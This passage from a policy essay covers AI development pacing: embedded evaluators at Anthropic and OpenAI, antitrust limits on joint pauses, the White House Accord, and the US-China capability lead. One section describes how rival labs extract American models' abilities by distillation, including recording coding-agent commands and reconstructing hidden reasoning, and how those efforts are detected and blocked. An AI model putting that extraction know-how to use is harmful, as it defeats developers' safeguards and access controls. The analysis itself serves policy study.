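Anthropic admitted its first embedded evaluators on 15 October, 33 days after the essay. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes Anthropic's arrangement, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes OpenAI's.

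| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR employees | METR, Transluce, Goodfire and a six-person team from Apollo Research |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs |
| Publication | No veto for Anthropic; METR can publicly dispute redactions | Apollo may publish unfavourable findings, but needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof for anything employees tell it |

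Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's agreements but says they fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. He is also troubled that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord it signed in September and did not mention Altman's promise. In the simulation's terms, OpenAI looks like a cautious reciprocator, answering a gesture with a smaller one. Apollo's assignment lasts only four months, so a fuller arrangement may follow.

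Anthropic's record is also uneven. It gives only METR employee-like access. SecureBio, which is reviewing the section on chemical and biological weapons in an Anthropic risk report, has narrower access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters had reported earlier that both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Both also choose their own evaluators, although Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent and rules out those who own shares in the company they assess.

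Neither company's releases slowed visibly that autumn. On 18 September, six days after the essay, Reuters reported that Anthropic was considering a new model to counter the momentum of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Wang, Hu and Vinn, 2026, *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*). The three sources described a possible launch, which does not show that Anthropic brought one forward. According to Mint's *Anthropic mulls new AI model ahead of IPO*, Anthropic was also assessing the model's safety, and it declined to comment. Anthropic did face commercial pressure, however. Astra accounted for about 13% of business spending on AI and Claude Fable for about 8%, according to figures from Ramp, which manages company expenses. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 four days after the Reuters report, and two more models on 9 November.

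Anthropic moved closer to actual pacing on 30 November, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models. After training any model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model in research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* adds that during the delay Anthropic moved staff to security and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

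### How much these steps cost

Admitting evaluators does only a little to reassure a rival, because a company set on racing could admit them, risk embarrassing findings, and still train at full speed. The six-week delay is a bigger sacrifice. Amodei called it "very substantial", since American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Epoch AI estimated in September that progress on its index was 14 points a year, so six weeks comes to about 1.6 points. Anthropic probably lost less than that because other research continued.

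Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, puts the rise at about 7% but notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the cause is uncertain. Anthropic had also told investors in a filing on 26 October about a delay of more than a month. A share price measures expected profit, which may rise even while a company falls behind technically. But if markets reward announced delays, companies will have a reason to announce them whatever they intend.

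The 14-day wait is the least demanding of Anthropic's measures. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls it hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that once full recursive self-improvement begins, Claude will take six more generations to reach a dangerous level, so the waits would add at most 84 days. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would add roughly 12 to 18 months over six generations. That is close to the extra year or two Amodei hoped for in September, but Anthropic has not voluntarily adopted the longer wait.

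### The charge that pacing protects incumbents

A slowdown that applies equally to all developers keeps the leader ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei's essay partly supports the suggestion that a slowdown would serve Anthropic's interests, since it promises that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work without giving up commercial advantage. Karpf also doubts that the industry should regulate itself.

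Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes a related complaint from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company. He argues that regulating laboratories with large legal teams lets these incumbents write the rules and shut out everyone else. He also objects that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would enforce the rules. The Chinese newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory monopolies" that would keep China out.

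Some of Amodei's proposals would be odd choices for a company seeking protection. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would restrict the leader most and give followers time to catch up. In passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei says that states should be free to pass stricter laws than Congress in most areas, and that complying with a federal law should not shield companies from lawsuits. An incumbent seeking protection would have reason to want the opposite on both points. His request for legislation also partly answers Karpf, because Congress would set the limits instead of the companies.

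The charge is strongest when it concerns companies trying to reach the frontier, which would have to pay for audits and waiting periods before they had the revenue of a leading developer. Rules written for frontier developers would have little effect on companies that build products on existing models. Anthropic may be right that pacing is needed even if it would benefit, but that possible benefit is a reason to let someone else write the rules.

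### What a rival can observe

Rivals can see a model's release but not the start of its training. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining start in January. Release dates alone would hardly have revealed the six-week delay, which is shorter than an ordinary gap between products, such as the 48 days between Anthropic's launches of 22 September and 9 November. The October filing is better evidence than the essay, because a company that makes false statements to investors risks legal penalties.

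Embedded evaluators could see much more. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that tests on a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the July attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Evaluators can also measure how fast models are improving. In November METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. OpenAI released data on how its models' perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, changed over time. If every company published such figures regularly, rivals could compare them.

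METR now works with both companies, but it cannot simply tell one what it learns about the other. Anthropic withholds its model architecture partly because evaluators may also work for competitors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects have no access to the embedded team's work. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off applies here too, since the access needed to reveal cheating also exposes secrets. An evaluator can ease the problem by publishing only its conclusions, provided the rival trusts the evaluator.

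Without an agreed rule, developers could not identify a violation even if they could observe each other perfectly. Amodei wrote in September that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, so no single release could clearly break his proposal. The 14-day rule is more precise, but it exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research. A model that finds errors in its successor's training data, for example, may make the successor both safer and more capable. Because the pledges are so open to interpretation, each company can easily conclude that it has given more than the other, with Anthropic citing OpenAI's narrower evaluator agreements and OpenAI citing Anthropic's steady releases.

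### Retaliation by racing

A government can lift a retaliatory tariff once the other side complies, but an AI company that punished a rival by training faster would keep the capabilities it gained and add to the danger that had made it want to slow down.

Under the Stag Hunt payoffs used earlier, such a threat might not be credible. Suppose a rival races for one round and then returns to restraint. In the next round, a company gets 4 if it forgives the rival and 3 if it punishes the rival by racing. Racing is the better choice only if the company expects the rival to keep racing, in which case it gets 2 instead of 0. A company that sincerely fears the technology therefore has good reason to protect itself against continued racing but little reason to punish a lapse that has ended. A rival that understands this may expect to get away with short violations.

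Companies could retaliate more narrowly by publishing evidence of the breach or by no longer sharing safety research. Amodei relies instead on rewards, an approach he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz likes the recruiting method but doubts that the overall trade-off is worthwhile, because Anthropic draws its rivals into racing on capabilities as well as safety, and he considers its safety practices woefully inadequate.

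Such rewards depend on recruits and customers knowing what a company does. They can easily find out whether METR has an office at Anthropic or OpenAI. But if a company quietly starts its next training run six weeks early, recruits won't know about it and so won't turn down a job over it.

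## Written agreements among developers

A written agreement could spare companies these arguments over who has done enough, because it would state what each must do and how the others can check. But the agreement may break antitrust law. American companies can be taken to court for agreeing to supply less of something, whereas no court could strike down a missile treaty between Washington and Moscow for reducing the supply of missiles.

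### Why agreeing is riskier than acting alone

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts read this as a ban on unreasonable restraints. They usually apply the *rule of reason*, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they treat some agreements as illegal *per se*, whatever the companies' reasons for making them. These normally include agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that courts could treat a coordinated pause the same way, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

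Section 1 of the Sherman Act does not cover decisions a company makes alone. Courts have also refused to infer a conspiracy merely because competitors watch each other and behave alike, as Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. Tacit bargaining is therefore legally safer than a contract, though not entirely safe.

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay on pacing, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's xAI) in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly endorsing Amodei's proposals, and that a slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to any company slowing down by itself (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The complaint includes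 Amodei's statement that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

The public replies to Amodei seem like weak evidence of a conspiracy, since the only checkable promise among them was to admit evaluators, which doesn't limit anyone's output. A conditional pause would give plaintiffs stronger evidence. A company that stops training and says it will resume unless its rivals stop too has made something close to an offer, and a rival that then stops may seem to have accepted it. Irving's version of a pause includes such a condition, which makes it less of a sacrifice than stopping for good but could also make it legally riskier.

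### Four versions of a pause

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that developers pause work when tests reveal a dangerous capability. If a model failed, its developer would stop training it and stop work on similar models. Other developers would be told and would do the same. Work would resume once the developers had investigated the capability and met agreed safety thresholds. Felstead shows that the legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. The table adds two other forms of cooperation to his analysis.

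| Version | What the companies agree on | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Separate voluntary pauses | Nothing | Low |
| Shared testing standards | How to test a model | Moderate; probably the rule of reason |
| Pause triggered by a dangerous capability | To stop if any company's model fails | High; possibly illegal per se |
| Limit on the pace of development | To improve their models more slowly | Highest; probably illegal per se |

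Shared standards are safer because each company still decides what to do with its results. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act applies the rule of reason to organisations that develop standards. The law firm Holland & Knight considers the Act only partial protection for pacing agreements, and advises companies that the framing of a joint project matters. A court would view companies that fund safety research together but set their own timelines more favourably than companies that promise each other to slow down.

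An agreement triggered by a dangerous capability restricts output, but only after a test has identified a hazard and only until the developers have dealt with it. Companies could reduce the legal risk by signing separate contracts with the same outside auditor, who would run the tests and tell everyone when to stop. Felstead finds this easier to defend than a direct contract, though one company's failed test would still suspend another company's work. A general limit on pace isn't tied to a particular hazard, so it looks most like the output limits that courts condemn.

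The features that would make a pause credible also make it easier to prosecute. Felstead lists commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defection. An arms control negotiator would insist on all four, but they also help to prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are.

Good intentions may not do much to protect an agreement from antitrust law. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead sees some merit in the argument that AI is different because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from the companies. The scale of the harm is a better distinction than who suffers it, since a collapsing bridge also kills people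 who never hired the engineer. Courts also sometimes decline to apply the per se rule to an arrangement they have little experience with, and they have never judged an AI pause.

Even a company that expects to win may not want to spend years in court. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all sue, and private plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. If a court found that an illegal slowdown had cost 20 million subscribers $3 each per month for six months, the damages would be $360 million, tripled to $1.08 billion.

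### What each remedy would need

*An antitrust waiver* would exempt certain conduct from antitrust law. Amodei asked for a narrow one covering "certain kinds of safety conversations". By early October, however, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). Regulators can promise not to sue, but that promise does not bind the states or private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers. Stopping those lawsuits would require an act of Congress.

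A statutory safe harbour would protect only companies that met conditions set by Congress. Legislators would have to define which dangers justify a pause, who decides that one has appeared and when work may resume. Without a new law, the antitrust agencies could still publish guidance, as they did in 2014 for companies that share information about cyberattacks. *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a law-firm analysis published on Mondaq, calls the 2014 guidance a useful model for exchanging technical warnings, but says it probably does not settle any questions about the pace of development or the timing of releases. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance.

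Regulation that binds all firms would remove most of the antitrust problem, because a company that stops when the law requires it to is not conspiring with anyone. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. Congress would have to choose the capability thresholds itself and give someone the power to enforce them.

A law could bind every large developer without slowing development. In the autumn Anthropic gave members of Congress a draft bill that would require testing, incident reports and regular reviews by registered outside evaluators. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that it could foreseeably, and soon, cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological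 weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape. Companies that wanted to agree to slow down before a model became that dangerous would still need permission.

### The cartel objection

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". He suspects that the companies want both rules that keep newcomers out and permission to stop competing with each other.

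An invented example shows why an enforcer would worry. Suppose four companies each spend $3 billion on a new flagship model every four months, or $9 billion a year. If one company stretched the interval to six months, it would lose customers to the other three. If all four did so, customers would have no better alternative, and each company would save $3 billion a year. Companies that cared nothing about safety would therefore have the same financial reason to sign the agreement as companies that feared a catastrophe.

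Other antitrust officials doubt that an exemption is necessary. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law leaves room for coordination on safety and offered to meet any developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise sees more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. These assurances are of some use to companies that want to share test methods or warn each other about attacks. But Kanter also said that companies do not need to coordinate to deliver safe products, which supporters of a joint slowdown dispute.

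The safeguards the lawyers recommend have a similar limitation. On Mondaq, they advise companies to define a collaboration narrowly, avoid exchanging commercially sensitive information, set fair rules for who may take part, check that they are not excluding competitors, and keep making their own decisions. Companies can follow all of this advice while writing a common test for hacking ability, but promising each other to stop training would break the last safeguard, because they would no longer decide independently when to train.

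A safe harbour for an actual pause would therefore need other protections. An outside auditor could decide when the pause starts and ends, using tests fixed in advance, so that the companies could not extend it for profit. Congress could set an expiry date and forbid discussion of prices. It could also make companies spend what they save on safety work, which would remove much of the temptation in the example, although someone would have to check what they counted as safety. Felstead opposes a general exemption and wants a narrow mechanism with conditions that stop companies from using it as cover for collusion.

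### The White House Accord

Eleven days after the subscribers sued, some of the same companies signed an agreement with the president's encouragement. Donald Trump and six executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names the six as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, and no Chinese developer is a party to the accord.

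Each company made four commitments:

1. Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensure that they do not hack into other systems.
2. Give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls.
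4. Appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the work and receive the reports.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the Accord sets no penalties, creates no certification process and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. Oversight falls to each company's own directors. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and three other officials, including Ferguson. The force is to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

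The Accord sets no ceiling on training compute, no waiting period and no capability at which a company must stop, so a signatory could meet all four commitments while training as fast as its chips allow. The commitments also do not require a company to show its audit results to the other signatories, so a rival learns little about whether it can safely slow down. Because the Accord does not limit development, it carries less antitrust risk than a pacing agreement would, but Crowell & Moring sees a possible problem in the signatories' promise to meet regularly and establish standards.

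The audits could also vary widely. The Accord does not name a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so a company could look for a lenient auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that the Accord needs rules for the profession. Both articles come from audit firms that would profit from such rules, but the concern is reasonable because the Accord lets each company choose its own auditor.

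Administration officials met the signatories on 3 December, 65 days after the signing, and set the first deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the terms:

| Deadline | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place; "aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

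By early December, the signatories had set dates for much of what they had promised in September. Anthropic and OpenAI had already gone further on outside evaluation through their agreements with embedded evaluators.

### Audits required by law

An Illinois law, SB 315, will require the developers it covers to have a safety audit every year from 2028. The Accord should produce its first auditors about a year sooner, but a signatory can dismiss its auditor or leave the Accord at any time, much as Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. A developer cannot exempt itself from a statute, and it can comply without its competitors' agreement, so the law avoids the antitrust problem. However, requiring audits will not by itself slow any developer down, and the requirement may not last. Anthropic's draft federal bill would override some state laws on outside evaluation. If Congress passed it in a form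 that covered SB 315, the requirement could end before the first audit took place.

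## A country that slows down alone

Congress could make every American developer slow down at once, but it has no power over developers in China. Amodei argued in September that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. By that reasoning, a seven-month lead allows at most seven months of delay. This assumes Chinese developers would continue at their present speed. In December 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk argued that they probably would not, because so much of their progress comes from following American models.

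### How large the lead is

American developers have built every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023. In data through December 2025, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

Such figures usually measure how long ago the leading models were as capable as the follower's are now. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, contrasts this backward-looking gap with a forward-looking one, the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier. A government considering a slowdown needs the forward-looking number, which is a forecast that depends on what the leader does in the meantime.

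Even the backward-looking number is imprecise. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model from December 2025, scored 144.6 on Epoch's index, with a confidence interval of 141.0 to 147.2. The frontier rises by about 14 points a year, so the interval covers more than five months of progress. Release dates also understate the American lead. ChinaTalk adds about two months to it because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before release, while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out.

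Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download them. The UK AI Security Institute found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, NDTV reports. For most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. On hacking tasks, Lyptus Research measured a lag of about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. A hacking ability that an American company restricts today may therefore be available in a freely downloadable model in about half a year.

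Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag for open-weight models since January 2026 is shorter, at four months, but its method favors these models. *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* explains that Epoch resampled its benchmark scores many times and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. A stricter rule raises the lag to six months. The average score gap was eight points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

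### What Chinese developers gain by copying

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has tried to estimate how far behind Chinese developers would be without American models to learn from. According to ChinaTalk's summary of its reasoning, the top American labs have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute, that advantage should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch observes.

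Other compute ratios would fit the observed gap equally well but greatly change the estimate of how much copying contributes. IFP's sixteenfold ratio is four doublings, so IFP in effect equates each doubling of compute with 3.25 months. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American share of total compute at 77% and the Chinese share at 12%. A Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security put them at 74% and 14%. Those shares give a ratio of five or six to one, which corresponds to eight or nine months at IFP's rate. Copying would then account for only a month or two. IFP's comparison of leading labs is probably more relevant, since national totals include many chips that are never used to train a frontier model.

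The direct evidence is also limited. IFP calibrated its figure partly on experiments by DeepSeek. In one, training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's strongest model raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. But DeepSeek owned both models, so the stronger model's reasoning was not hidden, and a small model has more to learn than one already near the frontier. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* adds that training a model on another model's outputs does not always improve it.

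ChinaTalk nevertheless argues that IFP's estimate of 6.5 months understates what Chinese developers gain, because distillation is only one way to benefit from being behind. It calls the whole effect "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. A lab that waits a few months can buy the same practice tasks and datasets for much less, adopt methods that American labs have already shown to work, and pick up ideas from blog posts and parties.

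Chinese developers have tried to distil American models on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed about 16 million exchanges that Chinese developers had used to extract Claude's abilities. MiniMax made more than 13 million of them and concentrated on coding, according to Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*. In September Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. It attributed 151 million exchanges, aimed at software engineering and other long tasks, to Alibaba. This counts against an argument on the blog Interconnected that China's big technology companies need distillation much less than the independent labs do because they have enough data of their own. The blog had pointed out that Anthropic had not caught any of those big companies. Part of the increase since February may reflect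 better detection.

Both American companies have since strengthened their defences. They hide their models' full reasoning and use classifiers, programs that flag suspicious requests. Anthropic also charges for requests that it recognises as distillation and refuses. It says early evidence suggests that the amount of data harvested has fallen by 90–99%, and it may give up 5–7% of its revenue as a result. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover hidden reasoning. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

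These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic cannot count harvesting it doesn't detect. A 90% cut in 180 million messages would still leave 18 million, more than the February total. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards. Resellers in China already offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' prompts and outputs as training data.

Coding agents are especially hard to protect from copying. They send commands to edit files and run tests, and most of these commands run on the customer's computer, so the company has to reveal them. A rival can record the commands, keep the sequences that ended in working code, and train its own model on them. It can then improve that model with reinforcement learning, using software tests to check the results. The rival doesn't need the original model's hidden reasoning for any of this. Researchers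 have also trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary.

The delay of one Chinese model is some evidence that the defences are working. Z.ai (also called Zhipu) missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. If IFP's estimate is right and the safeguards hold, the gap should widen by several months during 2027. The cause will be hard to identify, though, because new American limits on Chinese access to overseas computing also took effect in November. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), expects the loss of distillation to hurt updates between major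 releases sooner, and the loss of computing to hurt the training of new flagship models.

### Slowing training compared with delaying release

ChinaTalk considers two ways the United States might slow down. The country could limit what goes into development, such as compute or the use of AI to automate AI research. Or it could let companies keep building but make them hold new models back longer for safety tests.

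Suppose that the best American model stands at level 0 today and that American developers normally gain one level a month. Chinese developers working alone would be at level −13, and would also gain one a month. By learning from released American models, they get halfway from what they could build alone to the best of those models, which puts them at −6.5. The halfway rule is invented, but it reproduces IFP's figures. After a year, the levels are:

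| American policy | Best American model | Best released American model | Best Chinese model | Actual gap | Gap the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 12 | 12 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Train at half speed | 6 | 6 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Release six months late | 12 | 6 | 2.5 | 9.5 | 3.5 |

When American developers spend a year at half speed, Chinese developers slow down too because they have less to copy, and the American lead falls by three months. If Chinese developers had kept up their usual pace regardless, they would have reached 5.5 in every row, and the lead would have fallen by six months, to half a month. A late release slows Chinese developers by the same amount because they have the same American models to copy, but American companies keep stronger models in-house.

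ChinaTalk reaches similar conclusions. It expects limits on training to shrink the American lead without eliminating it, and release delays to preserve the real gap or even widen it. It adds that each step up in capability takes several times more compute, so giving up a large share of compute would shrink the lead less than one might expect. At IFP's rate, American developers who gave up half their compute would lose about 3.25 months of the 13-month lead.

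Unfortunately, the policy that best protects the lead does the least to slow AI. As ChinaTalk acknowledges, a release delay is not pacing.

A release delay could also be hard to sustain politically. In the last row of the table, the actual gap grows to 9.5 months while the gap the public sees shrinks to 3.5, so voters and officials comparing products would conclude that China was catching up. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people in Washington had no clear answer when asked how large a lead would make a slowdown comfortable. Qian thinks that anxiety about China drives the debate more than benchmark scores do. If so, even good estimates of the lead may not persuade anyone to use it to slow down.

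### How the follower could still catch up

Chinese developers might learn to do without American models. They have already found important ways to use chips more efficiently. But ChinaTalk argues, following Anson Ho of Epoch, that there is little reason to expect labs with less compute to discover such improvements faster than labs with more. It adds that American labs can adopt Chinese discoveries too.

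But a shortage of models to copy could change what Chinese developers work on. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, Chinese media reported his view that copying Claude might keep closing the gap but would hardly ever let ByteDance surpass it. Another report attributed the ban to fear of the White House. A long American slowdown would give his approach more time to succeed.

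Theft is a bigger problem for a release delay than for slower training. Stealing the best American model at the end of the year would take China from level 2.5 to level 12 if American companies had only delayed release, but to level 6 if they had trained at half speed. In a scenario by the AI Futures Project, China steals both methods and finished weights but stays three to six months behind through 2028 because it lacks compute. But American developers keep advancing in that scenario. If they had stopped, China would catch up and stay level with them.

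China could also acquire more chips, which American export controls are meant to prevent. At IFP's rate, Chinese labs would gain about three months if they doubled their compute while American labs stood still.

The length of a slowdown matters more than any of these. In the example, if American developers halted completely, Chinese developers working alone would reach the level at which the Americans had stopped in 13 months, or in eight or nine if the national totals are the right measure of compute. After that they would be ahead and would no longer need anyone to copy. So the evidence on copying makes a delay of a few months look fairly safe, but gives much less support to an open-ended halt.

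Even some of IFP's own researchers are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides. Fist, Khan and colleagues express this doubt in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, although they want the United States to extend its lead to buy time for managing the risks.

### Promising not to use the lead

An AI lead large enough to reassure the US government may frighten the Chinese government. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers what happens if other governments come to believe that AI will soon give the United States a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning the power to dominate them permanently. The paper defines *trampling* as using that power to threaten another country's survival. Such dominance may never be technically possible, but a government that feared it enough might start a war to prevent it, even at the risk of nuclear escalation.

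Patell and Guest use "restraint" to mean a credible American commitment not to trample anyone, even after acquiring the power to do so. The commitment would limit how the United States uses AI, so the country could make it while still training models as fast as it liked. They see two main obstacles. A promise that binds the country today may not bind it once AI has made it far stronger, because it will then have more to gain by breaking the promise. And a government that means well may later change its mind or lose office.

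They use a simple model to show why a sacrifice meant to signal goodwill may fail to reassure. Suppose that each side would lose 30 in a war, and that an aggressive American government would gain 50 from dominating China while a restrained one would gain nothing. China does not know which it faces and will attack unless it sees some such sacrifice. A restrained government would sacrifice up to 30 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would sacrifice up to 80, because it would avoid the war and then gain 50 from dominating China. The aggressive government will match any sacrifice the restrained one is willing to make, so China learns nothing from it.

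A penalty that falls only on a country that breaks its promise works better. If the penalty for trampling China were more than 50, even an aggressive US government would hold back, and China would not need to know its intentions. Damage to America's reputation would probably be too small a penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other states would have little leverage over a country that no longer needed them. Patell and Guest therefore look for stronger commitments, some of which would require technology that does not yet exist.

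| Measure | Why a rival might believe it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regular diplomatic assurances | Repeated contact may show whether American aims are changing | Assurances cost nothing to give |
| Training American AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty | The systems would resist orders to trample | Training often fails, and the owner can retrain the system |
| More power for Congress over first strikes and covert action | A president would have to defy Congress | A fast strike by machines might fall outside the law's definitions |
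| Escrow: placing valuable assets with a third party | The United States would forfeit them if it broke its word | They may be worth little to a country with powerful AI, which might also seize them back |
| "Active shields": weapons that can fire only in response to an attack | They could not start a war | The United States could build other weapons or deceive the sensors |
| "Automatic degradation": a first strike disables key American assets | No official has to decide to impose the penalty | An enemy could fake the signal that triggers it |

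AI chips are a promising asset for escrow. The United States could house many of them in a country it has little control over and use them remotely as long as it kept its promise. If it broke the promise, the host could seize or destroy them. If the United States put up money instead, it would eventually expect repayment and could wait until then before attacking.

A commitment that made trampling impossible would be the surest, but also the hardest to verify. A rival would have to check that the AI systems it knew about could not or would not help with trampling, and that there were no secret ones. It would also have to worry that a harmless system might help design a dangerous successor or invent something that people could turn into a weapon.

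Some of the measures could backfire. If the Pentagon announced special oversight for weapons designed by AI, foreign governments might infer that such weapons were close. Patell and Guest also doubt that the United States would accept the more drastic measures, which would mean giving up part of its sovereignty, and they are not sure it should.

Assurances are more promising when the rival is uncertain. Suppose China would lose 150 units if the United States used a decisive advantage against it, and 30 units in a preventive war. China would then attack if it thought the chance of the first outcome was above 20%. Suppose it sees a 60% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60% chance that the United States would get one if so, and a 60% chance that it would then use it. The combined chance is 21.6%, so China attacks. If American assurances lower the last figure to 50%, the combined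 chance falls to 18% and China does not attack, even though it still sees an even chance that the United States would use a decisive advantage if it had one.

A slowdown in training could help in the same way, by reducing the chance that the United States gets such an advantage first. A release delay might have the opposite effect. In the earlier example, it widened the real American lead from 6.5 months to 9.5. If the Chinese government suspected this, it would have more to fear from unreleased American models.

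## Signals and talks between the United States and China

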